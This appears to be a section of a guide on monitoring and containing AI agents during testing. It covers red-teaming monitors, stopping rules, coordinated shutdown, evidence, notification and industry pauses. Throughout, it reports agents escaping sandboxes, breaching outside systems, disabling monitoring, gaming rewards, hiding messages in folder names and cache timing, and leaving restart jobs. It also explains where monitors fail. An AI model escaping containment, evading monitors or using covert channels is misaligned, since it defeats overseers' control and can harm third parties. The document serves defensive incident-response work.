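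Under Practice 4, developers should test their monitors by attacking them (red-teaming) and should assume that the model's output may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor. This assumption matters especially when the monitor is another AI model, because the agent it checks produced nearly everything it examines. Such a monitor should have few permissions beyond raising an alert.

The planted cases should include some in which the agent gains nothing. After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI found other cases of contact with external services that its monitoring had not always rated as severely as expected. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, one cause was that an attempt at outside access was sometimes judged to have failed because the agent didn't get the information it sought, even though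 requests had left the isolated environment.

Testers also need planted cases that the monitor's builders have never seen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the reasoning monitors in place by late August would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising exactly this behaviour. The result shows that the monitors can catch a repeat, but it probably overstates how quickly they would have caught the original without that hindsight.

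### Reading the model's reasoning

Written reasoning is the only monitoring layer that can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents that OpenAI staff use, including the agents' reasoning.

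Developers generally avoid penalising a model during training when its reasoning contains a bad plan. The penalty could train the model to give up such plans or only to stop writing them down, and a grader that sees only the text can't distinguish these outcomes. The penalty could therefore remove the warning without changing the behaviour.

According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw no clear sign that these models had become harder to monitor. That is reassuring about this mistake, but it doesn't show that deliberate or heavier grading would be harmless.

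Reasoning has since become a less reliable source of information about another model, GPT-6 Astra. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in *monitorability*, meaning how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Controllability*, the ability to shape written reasoning on request, rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. This gives testers a reason to trust the text less, because the better a model can shape its reasoning, the less certain it is that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. Forkast calls the rise an improvement, which it may be for some users.

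A catch rate therefore applies only to the monitor and model it was measured on. If testers measured 90% on Sol, they have to plant violations again for Astra before they rely on that number. They should also give more weight to records from the harness, host and network, which don't depend on what the model writes. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, since a plan that appears there is as useful a warning as before. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool use by Astra in its products, although it says this takes significant computing power.

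### Published figures on coverage and delay

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about how much of its work it monitors, but mostly in words rather than numbers. Before July, its reasoning monitors covered "many" frontier training runs and "a significant majority" of internal use of coding agents, descriptions that outsiders can't check. By late August, it required the monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* notes that weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna remain exempt in evaluations. According to The Next Web, the new monitoring requires 20% more computing.

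Requiring monitoring doesn't guarantee that all work is monitored. On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during routine coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the company detected both cases the same day. OpenAI has also acknowledged that when an agent launches a new job, monitoring may cover the agent but not the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the company's plan to require a safety case for the monitoring of each kind of workload and to automatically end any workload that falls short. Testers elsewhere can look for the same gap by comparing the list of running jobs with the list of monitored ones.

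Detection can take minutes or weeks. When an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June, the company found out 54 days later, in a review of past activity. In the September case, its monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside chatbot. An alert that fast would leave time to respond during an intrusion like the July one into Hugging Face's systems, which unfolded over about two days.

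An automated security alert started OpenAI's investigation in July, and the September alert is a clearer example of automated detection. The Next Web therefore goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers. But the article also describes a two-month campaign of edits on a public website, apparently by AI agents, that no company's monitoring uncovered. And although a person began to review the September alert within three minutes, the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

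## When to stop a test and when to resume

An alert does little good if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Testers can make most of these decisions before a run, when they aren't tired or reluctant to lose a week's work.

### Conditions to write down beforehand

Lu gives three conditions under which activity must stop: it could affect real systems or people outside the test, it exceeds the agreed limits, or testers can no longer monitor it adequately. "Stop if the agent becomes dangerous" would leave too much to whoever is on duty at three in the morning, so each condition has to become something that a person or a program can check. For the payroll agent, they might read:

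- **Outside effects.** The agent's machine sends traffic to an unapproved address, the agent obtains a working login for a live system, or it contacts anyone who isn't part of the test.
- **Limits.** The run passes 12 hours or its computing budget, or the agent starts a program on a machine that the plan doesn't list.
- **Monitoring.** The log receives no entries for two minutes, the monitor stops responding, or someone finds an altered record.

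The word "could" means that the agent doesn't have to use the login before the run ends.

The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies want shutdown policies to cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering. Control failures are a useful addition to Lu's list. If testers find that the firewall was never switched on, they should stop the run even if the agent hasn't noticed.

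A loss of monitoring is probably the easiest stopping condition to ignore, because nothing has visibly gone wrong. But testers can't count a run as clean if they couldn't see part of it, so they gain little by letting it continue.

### Graded responses

Most alerts don't justify stopping every agent, so the following scheme matches the response to the event. The times are suggestions, and a team with a weaker outer boundary should shorten them.

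| Event | Automatic response | Human decision | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Odd action*: the agent lists files outside its folder | Record more detail and flag the run | Does this need closer observation? | By the end of the run |
| *Contained escape*: the agent leaves the inner sandbox, and the outer boundary holds | Pause the run and page the lead tester | Continue for study, or end the run? | 30 minutes, after which the run ends |
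| *Monitoring lost* | Pause the run | Is the record complete enough to continue? | 30 minutes, after which the run ends |
| *Limit exceeded* | End the run and everything it started | Was the limit wrong, or the agent's conduct? | Before the next run |
| *Possible outside effect* | Cut outside connections, end the run, revoke its credentials and pause similar agents | Who may be affected, and how far should the stop extend? | 30 minutes for the scope; notice the same day |
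| *Several runs involved* | Stop all similar agents and block use of the model | Should other work with this model stop too? | Within the hour |

"Similar agents" are those that share the model, the environment or a service with the agent that caused the alert.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has sent its most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly requires proof to continue rather than proof to stop, but it is still slow. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so over the full hour an agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions before anyone has to stop it.

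Participants in a government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The initial response therefore has to be automatic, at least for effects outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

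Ending one run over a false alarm disrupts little. Pausing all similar agents is much more disruptive, so that should require firm evidence, such as a network record, rather than a monitor's suspicion. People can also be too quick to dismiss an alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had rejected some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

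A run that ends early still belongs in the results. If testers discard every run that met a stopping condition, the remaining runs will make the agent look safer than it is.

Someone needs the authority to stop the test. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' message board, either then or after the server failed in early July. OpenAI has since promised to define who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

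### Letting a contained failure continue

Lu would let a run continue after an agent escapes an inner sandbox, as long as the outer boundary holds. If testers end the run immediately, they don't learn whether the agent would have damaged something or reported the flaw, and that knowledge could help them design better controls.

The main argument against this is that an agent that has just defeated one barrier is more likely than average to defeat the next. Testers may have estimated that the outer boundary fails in one run out of 1,000, but that figure covered all runs, and in most of them the agent never tested the boundary. The agent may also leave something useful for other agents. And if the run is part of training, continuing may reward the behaviour that testers want to study.

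Continuing to observe the agent seems justified if the test was designed for it, the outer boundary has no live connection, and the agent shares nothing with other runs. OpenAI's June run met none of these conditions, since its agents were using a server that much of the research network relied on. Testers who are unsure can freeze the virtual machine, check the outer boundary, and continue from a saved copy. The check is worth making even though the agent might notice the jump in the clock.

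### Shutting down everything the agent started

Stopping an agent may leave a good deal of its work running. It may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled a job for the next morning or saved instructions that a later agent will read. Lu's *coordinated shutdown* relies on a record, which the agents can't alter, of everything each agent has started and which permissions it used. When a stopping condition occurs, a controller uses the record to do the following:

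1. Find the related agents, programs and tasks, including agents that were only helping to run the test.
2. Disable anything that would start when the agent stops. A program may be waiting for a regular signal from the agent and begin a task when the signal ends.
3. Hand over any service that must keep running to a trusted replacement.
4. Stop the agents, and cancel running and pending work.
5. Disable schedules, revoke credentials, and remove saved instructions or settings that could restart the work.

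The independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In an emergency, this check must come after the stop to avoid delaying it. If there is also no time to search for hidden triggers, it seems best to cut the outside connection before shutting the system down, so that anything the shutdown sets off stays inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's clean-up shows how much an agent can leave behind. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but six days later they found another version still running.

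A day before the clean-up, agents built on a different model had found a signing key and some code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and had used them to create a new administrator login. Nobody had told these agents about the earlier attack, and none of the earlier agents had to be running for this to work.

If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work to be safe. Shutdown also can't undo what an agent has already done to someone else's system.

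### Keeping evidence and repairing the environment

Practices 5 to 10 in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) cover what developers should do once a control incident has begun. A legal summary in the National Law Review goes through each practice.

Under Practice 5, developers should keep whatever model weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and logs an investigation needs. The logs should include actions that the controls rejected, since these may show what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell short of this because it relied on agents built on one of the models involved.

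Responders in a hurry may destroy evidence by wiping machines. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had stored with an outside service before removing them, and those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that led OpenAI to the victim. Keeping complete records can conflict with privacy duties and normal deletion schedules, so the lawyers' summary advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident.

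Under Practice 6, developers should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. They should also revoke every credential the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and close hidden communication channels and back doors.

Practice 7 sets conditions for restarting a test. The developer rebuilds from verified copies of the weights, harness, container images and tool settings, and patches or reports the flaws the agent exploited. Staff then check that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown all work. They should also verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk the company has accepted.

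A fix can pass a replay of the original commands and still leave other routes open. After the package server failed in July, OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the addresses that agents had exploited. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the server failed, as intended. A day and a half later, agents got out by another method, although a replay of June's commands would have passed. They also rebuilt their message board by putting messages in the names of folders, where they had previously used files. The developer should therefore also let a red team look for new routes, and should test how the agent behaves in similar situations. Anthropic has added a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, which is closer to such a test than an exact replay is.

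The agencies ask that recovery from an incident during training neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. If a developer fixes the environment but continues from the latest checkpoint, the model keeps whatever it learned from the flaw. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing. When Anthropic later added an escape detector to its training environments, it modified the detector to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection.

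### Telling the people affected

The last three practices apply throughout an incident. Practice 8 is the duty to notify affected parties and help their responders. Under the same practice, model developers, evaluation firms and infrastructure providers should share lessons with each other, which would help when several developers use the same faulty test environment. Under Practice 9, developers meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Practice 10 is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

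Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July. Other cases took much longer. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. If that period starts at discovery, the bill would prevent delays like OpenAI's in notifying victims other than Hugging Face, but only when the developer already knows what happened, so faster notice would still depend mostly on faster detection.

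### An invented incident from alert to restart

A company runs 40 copies of the payroll agent overnight. It keeps a gateway to approved package hosts because testers couldn't predict every package the agent would need. The plan allows a contained escape to continue if the lead tester agrees.

| Time | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | In run 17, the agent lists files outside its folder. (*Odd action*) | The controls record more detail. Nobody is woken. |
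| 02:31 | The agent gets out of the inner sandbox. (*Contained escape*) | The controls pause the run and page the lead tester. The verifier finds the outer boundary intact, and at 02:44 she lets the run continue. |
| 02:56 | The gateway records a request to a server that isn't on the list. (*Possible outside effect*) | The controls cut the outside connection, end run 17, revoke its credentials and pause the other 39 runs. |
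| 03:05 | The verifier finds a job due to restart the agent's script at 04:00, and a note in the shared package store. The agent in run 31 has followed the note. (*Several runs involved*) | The controls cancel the job, stop all 40 runs and block use of the model. |
| 03:25 | Staff identify the server's owner, a small software firm. | The senior person on call keeps the model blocked and tells the firm what reached its server and when. |

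In the morning, staff copy the machines before destroying them. Two reviewers read the transcripts, and a model from another developer checks their account. The reviewers find that an approved host had redirected the agent's request elsewhere and the gateway had followed the redirect. They also find that the agent couldn't finish the task within the rules, because it needed a package nobody had approved.

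The team adds the package, stops the gateway from following redirects and gives each run its own package store. The gateway now blocks a replay of run 17. But a red team gets data out through name lookups, which the replay didn't cover, so the team blocks those as well and repeats its checks.

On the sixth day, the senior person responsible accepts the remaining risks in writing. The team restarts with one run from a new image, then five, then 40. It also changes the plan so that testers may no longer let a contained escape continue while the gateway has an outside connection. The testers learned something about the agent by observing it for 12 minutes, but the delay also allowed it to contact a stranger's server. Runs 17 and 31 count as violations, so the agent stays in the isolated stage.

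### When a company pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work across much larger parts of their research.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, evaluations | Transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet | All cyber evaluations from 23 July | Brief for internal tests; external tests had resumed by 31 August | New safeguards, and outside testers' commitment to a set of practices |
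| Anthropic, training | Its own incidents and the one at UK AISI | Higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August | Manual review or an updated classifier |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger security and monitoring, and for the largest run more evidence of alignment |
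| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Repairs, security tests, and better monitoring and shutdown |

Fortune (2026) describes the August pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic, the second leading company to disclose a pause, paused training of unreleased models, but Anthropic's own account mentions only the higher-risk training environments.

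Stopping evaluations also has a drawback, because outside testers can't look for dangerous hacking skills in a new model while their access is suspended. If training continues in the meantime, the model may change before anyone tests it again. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving safety work to its more secure machines first.

The conditions for resuming were mostly broad aims, and each company judged for itself whether it had met them. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the agent reached the chatbot 23 days later. The repairs had clearly left a gap, though this doesn't prove that the restart was reckless.

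OpenAI has ended its September training pause and published better evidence about its repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication, and that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. The agents also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

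OpenAI says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The company repaired the flaws before it resumed training, but a more difficult route may remain. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found flaws, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

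OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. It will keep doing so until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what that would require. OpenAI also announced the restart 22 days after it happened, so outsiders couldn't object beforehand.

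### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic paused that summer even though it no longer had a general commitment to do so. In February 2026 it had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that a company pausing alone may let a less careful rival overtake it.

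The obvious criticism of the new policy is that it no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), which was premature because both companies paused voluntarily within six months. But those pauses followed public incidents, lasted weeks and covered selected work, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop for a year because a safeguard it needed didn't exist yet.

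Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for tools to coordinate across companies and countries. A shared rule would address the worry that rivals will continue when one company stops, if its conditions for stopping and resuming were specific enough for an outsider to check.
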